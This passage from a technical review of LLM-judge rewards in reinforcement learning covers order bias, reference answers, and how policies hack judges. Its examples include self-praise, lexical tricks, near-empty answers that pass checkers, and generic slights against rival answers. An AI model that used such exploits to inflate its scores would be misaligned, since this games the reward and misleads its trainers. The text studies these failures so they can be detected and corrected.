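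The derivation does not explain one result. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on purely random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Proposed explanations include clipping that strengthens the model's existing tendencies and test problems that the model had memorized. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites other experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes hurt.

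### Adding a known bias to a judge

With an ordinary judge, researchers can't observe the bias b separately from quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang and colleagues, avoids this problem by adding a bias of its own. In its test environment, CHERRL, one judge grades each answer against a rubric. A second judge checks for one feature, and answers that have it get a bonus of 0.5. The policy trains on the sum of the grade and the bonus, while the researchers track the first judge's grade, which they call the clean reward.

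The features were particular words or stock phrases (lexical bias), blessing phrases (tone), explicit self-praise, and a fixed structure such as exactly three sections (format). Wang and colleagues tested each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine. In all eight runs, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The clean judge may have its own biases, but when two of the researchers graded a sample of answers, their scores differed from the judge's by an average of only 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

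In six of the eight runs, the policy hacked the reward, with the training score rising while the clean reward fell or stopped improving. The two scores stayed close together in the other two runs, which tested tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect the features were too rare in those domains for the policy to discover them in the time available.

Hacking is counted as starting at the first step where the bonus clearly inflates the average score and the feature is also common among top-scoring answers. The starting step used is the most frequent result across twelve combinations of thresholds, and the table gives the range in brackets.

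| Dataset | Added bias | Onset step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |

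The VerInstruct runs use IFBench, a test of instruction following, as the benchmark, and the other runs use HealthBench. The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without an added bias raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4. All three hacked VerInstruct policies scored below the untrained model. On HealthBench, the lexical and tone policies kept a small part of the normal gain, and the self-praise policy fell 6.7 points below the untrained model. Self-praise did the most harm on both datasets, even though the policies discovered it last.

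Some of this damage would not have shown up on a general chatbot benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the VerInstruct policy that had learned self-praise scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without an added bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gives higher scores to some of the same features.

### How soon a policy finds a bias and how fast it spreads

Wang and colleagues call the first of these properties discoverability and measure it by the onset step. They explain differences in onset with an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps, the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones. Within each dataset, features with higher ratios had earlier onsets. This is plausibly because training reinforces good answers along with any features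 they happen to have.

Six runs are not much evidence for this rule. Wang and colleagues say that it also holds for bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but they repeated only two of the settings at those sizes, and their numbers don't support the claim. With a bonus of 0.3, lexical bias on HealthBench had a lower ratio than format bias on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88) but a much earlier onset (step 133 against step 316). The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1.0. The ratio may be a poor guide when the tasks differ.

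Egashira and colleagues offer better support for the general idea. In each of 51 runs, a different three-word phrase made the checker pass any answer. The outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start and whether it correlated with correct answers. Rarer phrases tended to spread if they correlated with correct answers and to die out if they correlated with wrong ones. Common phrases that correlated with wrong answers ruined training.

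Exploitability is how fast the feature spreads once hacking has begun. In five of the six hacked CHERRL runs, all but the one for format, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. When Wang and colleagues directly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded in 100% of trials for lexical bias, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. A larger bonus made little difference to the speed. The format feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers at all three bonus sizes, while lexical bias on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps.

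### Predictions for the five corrections

Order swapping removes bias that depends on position alone. The policy cannot bring that bias back, so the benefit should last. A feature that helps an answer in both positions still earns extra reward. Showing answers in random order already removes position bias from the expected gradient, so the main gain from judging both orders should be less noise. More generally, choosing a judge setting at random for each rollout gives the same expected gradient as averaging over all the settings, as long as the update is linear in the scores.

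A reference answer reduces b by giving the judge something to check the response against. But it also gives the policy a new feature to produce, which is resemblance to typical references. The correction should last where a response must be right to match the reference, as with a number, and fade where suitable wording or structure is enough.

Rubrics also act on b, but the policy can still exploit anything the criteria leave out and any criterion the judge credits too easily. Rubrics should therefore help at first and lose part of their benefit as training continues.

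The biases that calibration can correct depend on its inputs. A mapping that only rescales scores cannot change which of two rollouts ranks higher, so an overrated answer keeps its rank. Adjusting for how leniently the judge treats a prompt is redundant under GRPO, which already cancels that leniency. Adjusting for a feature of the answer, such as length, reduces b, but is likely to fail when training changes how that feature relates to quality.

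Using a panel of judges reduces the effect of any one judge's biases but not of the biases they all share, so the policy will probably learn to exploit the shared ones.

### Biases that policies do not find

These predictions could fail if the policy never finds a bias it could exploit. The two CHERRL runs without hacking are examples. Egashira and colleagues report another, in which an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with the "python" error never wrote the word, and training went as well as with a correct checker. The bias's reliability also matters. The models in the main experiment did not exploit the word when it worked only half the time. A wrong answer containing "python" then earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer earned 1.

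*Which Loopholes Get Found?* offers a measure, called exposure, for predicting which loopholes a policy will find. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded examples of a pattern in each training step. It is calculated by multiplying the rate at which the starting policy produces the pattern, the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it, and the number of rollouts per step. The experiments covered 14 known tricks against math judges, such as answering with a single bracket. In ordinary use, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers contained one. Without help, the policy exploited none of the tricks in 300 steps.

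The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy to produce the tricks at different rates and ran GRPO against seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The policy exploited the judge only on hard prompts, where few answers earned a reward, so each successful trick received an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy prompts.

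Some errors also depend on the answer but are too specific to one prompt for the policy to learn a general trick from them. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that replaced correct answer keys with the model's own wrong answers. The average loss across five math benchmarks was 1.5 points with 10% of the keys replaced and 9.8 points with all of them replaced. These losses matter, but they are far smaller than the collapse that "python" caused.

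This objection is stronger for strange tricks than for common judge biases. Policies already vary in length, tone, formatting and self-praise from one rollout to the next, so training has examples to reinforce from the start. Low exposure at the start also doesn't guarantee safety later. In three of the six runs where the researchers had used fine-tuning to teach the policy just two tricks, the second trick later replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. Blocking the leading trick in two runs delayed hacking by only 10 to 20 steps, because another trick took its place.

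## Swapping the order of answers

Order bias is the clearest case of a judge error that the policy can't influence, so a correction for it has a good chance of still working when the judge becomes a training reward.

### The arithmetic of a swap

Suppose an answer should beat its rival 60% of the time, but the judge adds 20 percentage points to the win rate of whichever answer comes first. The answer then wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second and its rival gets the bonus. Averaging the two rates gives the correct 60%.

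The table compares ways to turn these verdicts into a reward, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It assumes that random errors in the two verdicts on a pair are independent.

| Procedure | Mean reward | Bias | Variance | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, answer always first | 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.16 | 1 |
| One call, random order | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Both orders, average the verdicts | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 2 |
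| Both orders, disagreement earns 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Both orders, disagreement earns 0 | 0.32 | −0.28 | 0.22 | 2 |
| Both orders, discard disagreements | 0.73 | +0.13 | 0.20 | 2 (4.5 per pair kept) |

Randomizing the order of the answers already removes the bias. Judging both orders also lowers the variance from 0.24 to 0.10, but most of that reduction comes from calling the judge twice. Two calls with independently random orders would have a variance of 0.12.

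*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a pair as a tie when the two verdicts disagree. If a tie earns half a point, this is identical to averaging the verdicts. If it earns nothing, an answer with true win probability p earns p² − 0.04 on average. Better answers still earn more, but the rule favors policies of uneven quality. A policy whose answers have win probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 equally often earns 0.36, while one whose answers always have 0.6 earns 0.32. Discarding the disagreements instead exaggerates the better answer's lead and loses 56% of the pairs.

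Ties also discard information, because a judge may favor the first slot strongly in one order and only weakly in the other. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used the probabilities a judge assigned to "better", "tied" and "worse". When they took Llama-3.1-8B's most likely verdict in each order and called disagreements ties, its accuracy on RewardBench's answer pairs was 56.7%, with ties counting as half right. When they averaged the probabilities over both orders before taking the most likely verdict, accuracy was 73.1%. Squared error became slightly worse, because this method picks a winner even when the judge is nearly undecided. Using the mean of the distribution as a graded score avoided most of this trade-off, with 73.2% accuracy and a lower squared error. These tests used fixed answers, but a graded score should also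 suit GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of ties.

### How large the order effects are

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges on each benchmark's answer pairs, first in their original order and then reversed. On PPE-IFEval, a test of instruction following, the judge RRM-7B chose the better answer 75.8% of the time in one order and 29.6% in the other. The average is 52.7%, barely better than chance. Swapping the order would remove this judge's preference for one position, but the remaining reward would carry almost no information about quality.

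The researchers' own judge, Rubric-ARM, varied by at most 1.8 points on any of six tests when the order of the answers changed. They credit this stability to shuffling the answers while training the judge with reinforcement learning. However, they did not train a comparison judge without shuffling, and an earlier rubric judge trained only with supervised fine-tuning varied by 2.5 points on average, against 22.1 for RRM-7B. Much of the stability may therefore have another cause.

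Larger models can also have strong order effects, at least with images. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with human preferences on 88.7% of image pairs in the original order and 56.1% in the reverse order. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 91.7% and 61.5%. Automatically written rubrics narrowed GPT-5's gap from 32.6 points to only 28.2, even though the prompt also told the judge to ignore the order. Rubrics written with the help of human preference examples narrowed it to 9.3 points.

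The size of the effect varies widely between text judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three of them on news summaries, and all three leaned toward the second slot. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose the second slot in both orders for 794 of these pairs and the first slot in both orders for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent pairs, with 68 for the second slot and 38 for the first. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where judges ranked five answers at a time, each position won between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected without bias. That paper still randomizes the order on every call, which is sensible because it requires no extra calls.

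Accuracy averaged over both orders doesn't reveal these differences. As *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out, a pair with inconsistent verdicts always counts as 50% correct. One judge with 75% accuracy could be consistently right on three quarters of the pairs and consistently wrong on the rest, while another could be consistently right on half and inconsistent on the other half. Swapping would help only the second judge.

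### Order effects inside a rubric

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, so there is no second answer to swap, but the order of the items in its rubric can still change the score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight judges with rubrics that described each score from 1 to 5. The descriptions were listed in ten orders, so that every score appeared in every position twice. An unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference.

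These effects changed which answer ranked first. The researchers ranked four answers to each prompt, once with the usual order of scores and once with the average over all ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, it changed on 21% to 38%. Some of these changes may come from broken ties, since whole-number scores often leave several answers in first place and averaging over ten orders can separate them. In GRPO, a different top answer still means the update reinforces different text.

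When a single prompt asked for scores on several criteria, moving a criterion to another position also changed its average score, by up to 0.80 points on a 5-point scale. A shift that was the same for every rollout would cancel within a GRPO group, but a judge may change its score for one answer and not for another.

In experiments by Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, telling the judge to ignore the order of the score descriptions made almost no difference. Averaging its scores over several orders worked better. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, while scoring ten times with the same order gave only 8%. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. They trained no models on these scores. In GRPO, a trainer could draw one random order for each prompt and use it for the whole group. Score shifts common to all rollouts in the group would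 then cancel, and the rest would average out over many groups.

### Why the correction should last

The argument that swapping keeps working during training has three premises: the order is random, the policy has no information about the order when it writes, and the bonus for a slot doesn't depend on the answer's content.

Training code can easily guarantee a random order, and sometimes the order is effectively random without shuffling. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, the policy generates two images per prompt, and the judge compares them once, in a single order. Both images come from the same policy, so neither slot tends to receive better images or images with a particular feature. Training with GPT-5 as the judge, without rubrics, raised an image generator's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.76. GenEval checks images with an object detector, so GPT-5's order bias can't have inflated that score.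 The gain fits the prediction that order bias adds noise without changing which features the policy learns to favor.

If the code draws the order after the answer is complete, the policy has no information about the order while generating the answer. With that information, it could be trained to use the wording that works best in each slot, but the slot bonus itself would not grow, because an answer receives it whatever it contains.

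The weakest premise is that the bonus is constant. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that order bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. This pattern could arise if an answer's position changed its log-odds of winning, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Suppose first position adds 2 to the log-odds and second position subtracts 2. An answer with a true win probability of 0.6 then averages 0.54 over both orders, and one with 0.7 averages 0.59. Swapping removes the preference for a position and keeps the better answer ahead, but the lead is still only half its true size.

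This dependence on quality doesn't reward any particular wording, and it could make swapping more useful as training goes on. If rollouts become more alike, order will decide more of the comparisons between them, so the swap will remove more bias than it did at the start. Durability, as defined here, would then exceed 1. Training would also produce more ties and get less signal from each comparison.

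### Answers that comment on their rivals

A more serious problem arises if the text an answer contains helps more in one position. Suppose the policy adds the sentence "Other answers to this question often repeat a common error." This might raise the answer's chance of winning by 0.1 when it comes first, because the judge reads the warning before the rival answer, and have no effect when it comes second. In the earlier example, the win probabilities become 0.9 and 0.4, which average 0.65 instead of 0.6. Swapping halves the sentence's benefit, but the policy still gains by adding it. If the sentence helps equally in both positions, swapping doesn't reduce its benefit.

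The policy doesn't see the rival answer while writing, so its comments about that answer have to be generic. They may still work, since self-praise is also generic and policies have learned to exploit it. If rollouts are compared with each other, such a comment gives no advantage once they all include it, but a rollout that leaves it out will do worse. There seems to be no published training experiment on answers that comment on their rivals.

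The incentive is stronger when the policy's answer is always in the same slot, which can happen when a trainer compares rollouts with fixed answers instead of with each other. *RRC* (2026), for example, bases a rollout's reward on how many fixed "anchor" answers it beats. If the rollout always comes first, every rollout for a prompt receives the same slot bonus, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping the order of the policy's answer and the anchor the same for each prompt, so that order bias cancels within the group.

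A fixed slot takes only one call per comparison and adds no noise from changing the order. But it gives the policy the full 0.1 for its warning about other answers, rather than the average of 0.05. The policy can learn to exploit its slot without being told which one it is in, because training reinforces whatever works there. The cancellation is also incomplete if the slot acts on the log-odds. When the policy is always in the favored position, the 0.7 answer's lead over the 0.6 answer shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03, whereas it shrinks to 0.05 when the judge sees both orders. Drawing the slot at random for each prompt and using it for every rollout in the group keeps the common bonus out of the update and prevents the policy from specializing in one position.

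### What swapping protects

Swapping or randomizing the order of answers protects only against a judge's preference for a position. It does not remove biases toward features of the text itself, such as padding, markdown or self-praise. Reflection AI still needed a length penalty, and one of its early training recipes collapsed when the policy exploited the reward model.

Consistency between the two orders is therefore a poor sign that a verdict is correct. A judge with a strong preference for long answers will choose the longer one in either position. Xu, Liu and colleagues keep only consistent verdicts when they train with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This filter removes many pairs where the verdict would have depended on order, but it can keep those where the judge chose an answer for its length.

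No published study seems to have trained the same policy with and without swapping. In their GRPO experiment, Xu, Liu and colleagues compared each rollout with an answer the policy produced by always choosing the most likely next token. Rubric-ARM judged each pair in both orders, and they averaged the two verdicts. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on instruction-following and preference tests rose from 46.8 to 55.4, but without a single-order run, it is unclear how much the swap contributed. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports only single-order training. A direct test would compare runs that place the rollout in a fixed slot, in a random slot and in both slots, with the same number of judge calls in each run. If the bonus the judge gives an answer for its slot is nearly independent of the text, the random-order and two-order policies should end up almost equally good.

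## Giving the judge a reference answer

Swapping doesn't fix errors caused by the text of an answer, which often occur because the judge doesn't know the right answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that a judge without a reference mostly rates how plausible an answer looks, and that policies learn to exploit this. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers even when told to recompute the result, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before giving a verdict. The judge's own answer serves as a makeshift reference, so it helps only on problems the judge can solve. A reference from an expert or a stronger model removes that limit, but it also gives the policy something new to exploit.

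### Three ways to use a reference

When a question has a checkable result, such as a number, the reference can serve as an answer key. The judge decides whether the rollout's result matches the reference, and the policy is rewarded for writing anything the judge mistakes for a match.

For an open-ended request, the reference can serve as an example of a good answer. The judge compares the rollout with it for facts, coverage and style, so any resemblance that the judge treats as a sign of quality raises the policy's reward. Rubrics written from references, as in Gunjal and colleagues' method, can create some of the same incentive.

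A trainer can also have the judge compare each rollout with the reference and reward the rollout only if the judge prefers it. The policy then gets no reward for merely resembling the reference, but it can win by exploiting the judge's bias toward length, formatting or a confident tone.

### Judges with an answer key

Simple programs can also compare a result with a key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that such programs almost never accept a wrong math answer but reject about 14% of correct ones, for instance because an answer is written as "180 minutes" and the key as "3 hours". Language models are more flexible. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,000 responses with keys. The judge gpt-oss-120b was right on 95.9% and a widely used program on 67.0%. On a harder set of responses, which had split five strong models three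 to two, gpt-oss-120b was still right on 87.9%.

None of those responses came from a policy that had trained against the judge. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did train a policy against a judge, and one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, usually a generic opening phrase with no solution after it. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had the correct answer in its prompt but kept marking these responses correct. The researchers then tried ten nearly empty responses, some of them a single punctuation mark, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%.

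Having the judge reason first and vote over five attempts did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, worked better on math. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school math problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

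The most effective repair was to retrain the judge. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 answers, cut each off after its first sentence, labeled the fragments wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7B judge accepted 0.1% of the nearly empty responses and matched GPT-4o's level of agreement with human graders. The researchers had kept the ten test responses out of the training data, so the improvement extended beyond the examples the judge had seen, but a policy can try many more than ten such responses.

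Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested judges inside GRPO training, with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. A program checked each answer, and a judge reconsidered only the answers the program rejected. With an off-the-shelf judge of 1.5 billion parameters, the policy averaged 57.3 on six math benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when trained with the program alone.

The researchers then fine-tuned this judge. On a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected, it now recognized 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But it did worse as a training reward. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy did not, and those grades fell steeply toward the end of the run. The policy had learned to output single symbols or long gibberish. Its best checkpoint scored 55.6, so training with the more accurate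 judge lost most of the benefit.

Another judge, xVerify-3B, gave rewards within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. It gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and Huang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that this protects it, because text in an answer can steer a judge's reasoning. But for open-ended answers, Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges resisted hacking better than judges that don't reason. The findings may differ because matching a short result to a reference answer needs less reasoning than assessing a whole answer, or because the two studies used different judges and training methods.

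The policy never hacked the off-the-shelf 1.5B judge during training, although the judge accepted 23.6% of responses consisting of empty symbols when the researchers tested them directly. The policy probably never produced such responses during training. Similar weaknesses still existed in 2026, when a judge in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* accepted a response that promised a proof without giving one.

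### Reference mimicry

In open-ended tasks, a good answer can differ from the reference in almost every sentence, so the judge has to decide which similarities matter. Reference mimicry is gaining reward by resembling the references in ways that don't make the answer better. Suppose the references for a set of medical questions all say when to see a doctor and all end with a two-line summary. A policy that learns to do both may gain as much reward from the summary as from the advice about seeing a doctor, but only the advice improves its answers. One way to check whether a feature is an improvement is to ask whether a competent grader who has never seen the references would prefer answers that have it.

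The policy normally doesn't see the reference while writing, so it can't copy a particular sentence from it. It can copy only what is predictable across references, such as their usual length, layout, phrasing and habitual content. Say a judge adds 0.1 to the score when an answer and its reference both have a closing summary or both lack one, and subtracts 0.1 when they differ. If a share f of the references have a summary, always writing one earns 0.1 × (2f − 1) on average, and never writing one earns the negative of that. The incentive to write summaries is the difference:

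incentive = 0.2 × (2f − 1)

When 90% of references have a summary, the incentive is 0.16, which is large for a GRPO group, but it falls to zero when half of them do. References from a single model with strong habits therefore give the policy more to copy than references from several writers with different habits. Mixing writers helps less if the policy can predict the feature from the prompt, as when references for recipes nearly always use numbered steps.

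Repeated epochs, or passes through the same prompts, allow a second kind of copying. Each time a prompt comes up, the update favors the rollouts closest to its fixed reference answer, so after enough passes the policy may have partly memorized that answer. Its outputs would then resemble the reference answers more closely on training prompts than on new ones.

### When resemblance and quality come apart

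Even a flawless reference answer doesn't prevent mimicry. A rollout can match the headings, length and tone of a reference diagnosis while naming the wrong disease. If the judge gives partial credit for those features, it will overrate the rollout.

A systematic error in the references does more damage than scattered, unrelated mistakes, which the policy can't predict. If the references all recommend the same outdated dose, a judge that relies on them marks down the correct dose, and the policy can learn to give the outdated one.

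Many requests have several good answers. For example, plans for a weekend in Rome could be equally good whether they focus on museums, food or walking. The references might choose museums 50% of the time, food 30% and walking 20%. If the judge rewards matching the reference, museum plans get the highest average reward, and training pushes the policy toward proposing only those. Each plan is still good, but the policy loses variety without improving in quality.

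A policy can also become better than its references. If it is rewarded for resembling the reference, any improvement moves it away from the reference and may lower its reward. A policy rewarded for beating the reference instead has less to learn as it wins more often. At a win rate of 95%, all eight rollouts in a group beat the reference about 66% of the time, and those groups provide no training signal for GRPO.

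### References as examples on fixed answers

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of references as examples. They tested 11 open-weight judges on five datasets in which humans had picked the better of two answers. GPT-4o wrote the references, and each judge saw every pair in both orders.

| Judge prompt in Shi and colleagues | Average accuracy |
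|---|---|
| Plain baseline, no reference | 72.3% |
| Improved prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| Two earlier prompts that include a reference | 74.0% and 74.8% |
| Reference, reward similarity to it | 77.7% |
| Reference, with guidance on how to use it | 79.1% |

Including a reference helped little by itself, and most of the gain came from explaining to the judge how to use it. The guided prompt instructs the judge to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each answer matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it. That last instruction would encourage a policy to imitate the reference and penalize it for adding correct information that the reference lacks.

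Weak judges gained the most. Mistral-7B rose from 47.0% with the plain baseline to 69.6% with guided references, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. References also raised agreement between judges from 76.6% to 81.4%.

The prompt that rewards similarity is the most informative about training, because it tells the judge to pick whichever answer is closer to the reference, and a mimicking policy would exploit that. It still came within 1.4 points of the best prompt. On these fixed answers, resemblance to GPT-4o was a good sign of quality because GPT-4o generally knew more than the judges. When GPT-4o was the judge and had written the references, the similarity prompt scored 84.6%, compared with 86.9% for the plain baseline and 87.6% for guided references. Resemblance is a useful stand-in for quality when the judge lacks knowledge, but a fixed test can't show whether it remains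 one once a policy is rewarded for it.

### Training on reference-guided verdicts

Shi and colleagues also trained two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, on 60,000 prompts with references from DeepSeek-V3. They first distilled the models, training them to reproduce the references word for word, and then used direct preference optimization (DPO). For DPO, each distilled model wrote five answers per prompt and judged them itself, and the best and worst answers became a training pair.

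The researchers compared this judge with several other ways of choosing the pairs. ROUGE counts the words and word pairs that an answer shares with the reference, and BERTScore compares the two using a language model's internal representations of their words. ArmoRM is a reward model trained on preference data. AlpacaEval works like Arena-Hard, and both used GPT-4's answers as the baseline here.

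| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| + DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| + DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| + DPO with judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| + DPO with judge and reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| + DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

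Adding the reference improved all four scores, by 2.3 to 5.6 points, though the smallest gain, for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error. Even without a reference, the judge beat both similarity measures in every column. The reference helped substantially on coding and math, where there is often something definite to check. It helped Qwen less on creative tasks, as one would expect when many different answers are good.

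Better references gave better policies. With references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the final Llama model scored 44.4 on AlpacaEval. Much of the loss came from distillation, which on its own scored 28.7, compared with 53.9 using the stronger references. Training with the reference-guided judge still beat training with the judge without a reference, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

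This design can't show what long online training would do, because the models wrote all their answers before DPO began and then trained on the resulting pairs for a single epoch. The judge never graded answers from a policy already trained on its judgments, so no policy could find a trick, be rewarded for it and repeat it. Distillation also makes it harder to tell whether the judge encouraged mimicry, since the models had already learned DeepSeek-V3's habits before any judging. The policies also never outperformed their reference model, DeepSeek-V3, which scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard.

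### Rewards built on resemblance

Some trainers drop the judge's score and directly reward resemblance to the reference, which should make mimicry as easy as possible. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU, an old machine translation measure that counts how many of an answer's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference and penalizes answers that are too short. On pairs of chatbot answers, BLEU with five references picked the human favorite 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer.

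Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, training for one epoch on 5,000 difficult prompts. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6. Training on the same data with a reward model gave 45.9, and supervised fine-tuning on the references gave 40.0. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. On creative tasks, the BLEU-trained model scored about as well as the one trained with the reward model (66.7 and 67.2).

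These results are better than the thought experiments would suggest, which may be partly because the training run was short. The policy saw each prompt only once, so it couldn't memorize the references, and Chang and colleagues didn't test longer training. They also ran what may be the closest thing to a published check for mimicry. After training, 27.1% of the 7B model's answers and 51.6% of a 3B model's began with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references contained the word, so the models hadn't picked up this habit from them. The check covers only one phrase, though, so it provides little evidence about whether the models copied the references' length or layout, which are easier to imitate.

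*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) describes a related method in which a language model extracts checkable elements of content and style from each reference, and simple rules then score the rollouts on them. Self-praise can't raise a score under these rules, but the style score is still designed to reward resemblance to the reference.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents POLAR, a reward model that learns from data how to measure the similarity between answers. In pretraining, it learns to tell whether the same model wrote two answers, which largely means recognizing how a model tends to write. Fine-tuning on human rankings then shifts it toward the similarities people care about. During reinforcement learning with PPO, a rollout scores well if POLAR judges it to be similar to the reference.

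Training with POLAR raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3, while the best competing reward model reached 49.6. The math average rose from 67.6 to 72.2, which copying a style is unlikely to explain. For InternLM3-8B, supervised fine-tuning on the same references left the average unchanged at about 56.4, but training with POLAR raised it to 63.2, so the policy evidently learned something useful that direct copying didn't teach. The references account for only part of the gain. In a comparison of reward models without POLAR's special pretraining, giving the model a reference added between 1 and 2 points.

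All these scores were measured at the end of fairly short training. They show that rewarding resemblance can improve a policy that is well below the level of its references, but not what the policy does once it has learned most of what it can from them and the remaining reward is for matching their habits.

### References as rivals

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used the original model's answers as references to stop one kind of reward hacking. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO to write long factual answers. When they rewarded only the share of claims that were correct, that share rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but the new answers had a win rate of only 43.5% against the original model's, as judged by GPT-4o. Some of the added facts were true but had little to do with the question. They then added a bonus of 0.1 for any rollout that a judge preferred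 to the original model's answer. The win rate rose to 54.4%, and 68.1% of claims were correct. When they also gave a large reward for the number of correct facts, the win rate fell back to 45.7%. The comparison therefore protected relevance only when no other part of the reward outweighed it.

In *Echo-N1* (2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained a companion chatbot whose replies earned a reward only if they beat a reply by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose Gemini replies rated 3 out of 5 and removed prompts on which the chatbot already won consistently. But the Gemini replies stay fixed during training, so more prompts can become too easy as the chatbot improves.

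### Measuring mimicry over a long run

No published experiment seems to measure reference mimicry over a long online run. To do so, researchers could train the same policy against the same judge with and without references for several epochs, and save answers to new prompts at regular intervals. Human graders, or a gold judge that doesn't see the references, would rate these answers. The researchers could then compute durability from the share of poor answers that the training judge passes.

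To detect mimicry, they would track how closely each answer resembles its own reference and the references for other prompts of the same type. If the policy learns better content, its answers should move mainly toward their own references, whereas if it copies habits, they should move toward all of them. Comparing the results on training prompts with those on new prompts would reveal memorization.

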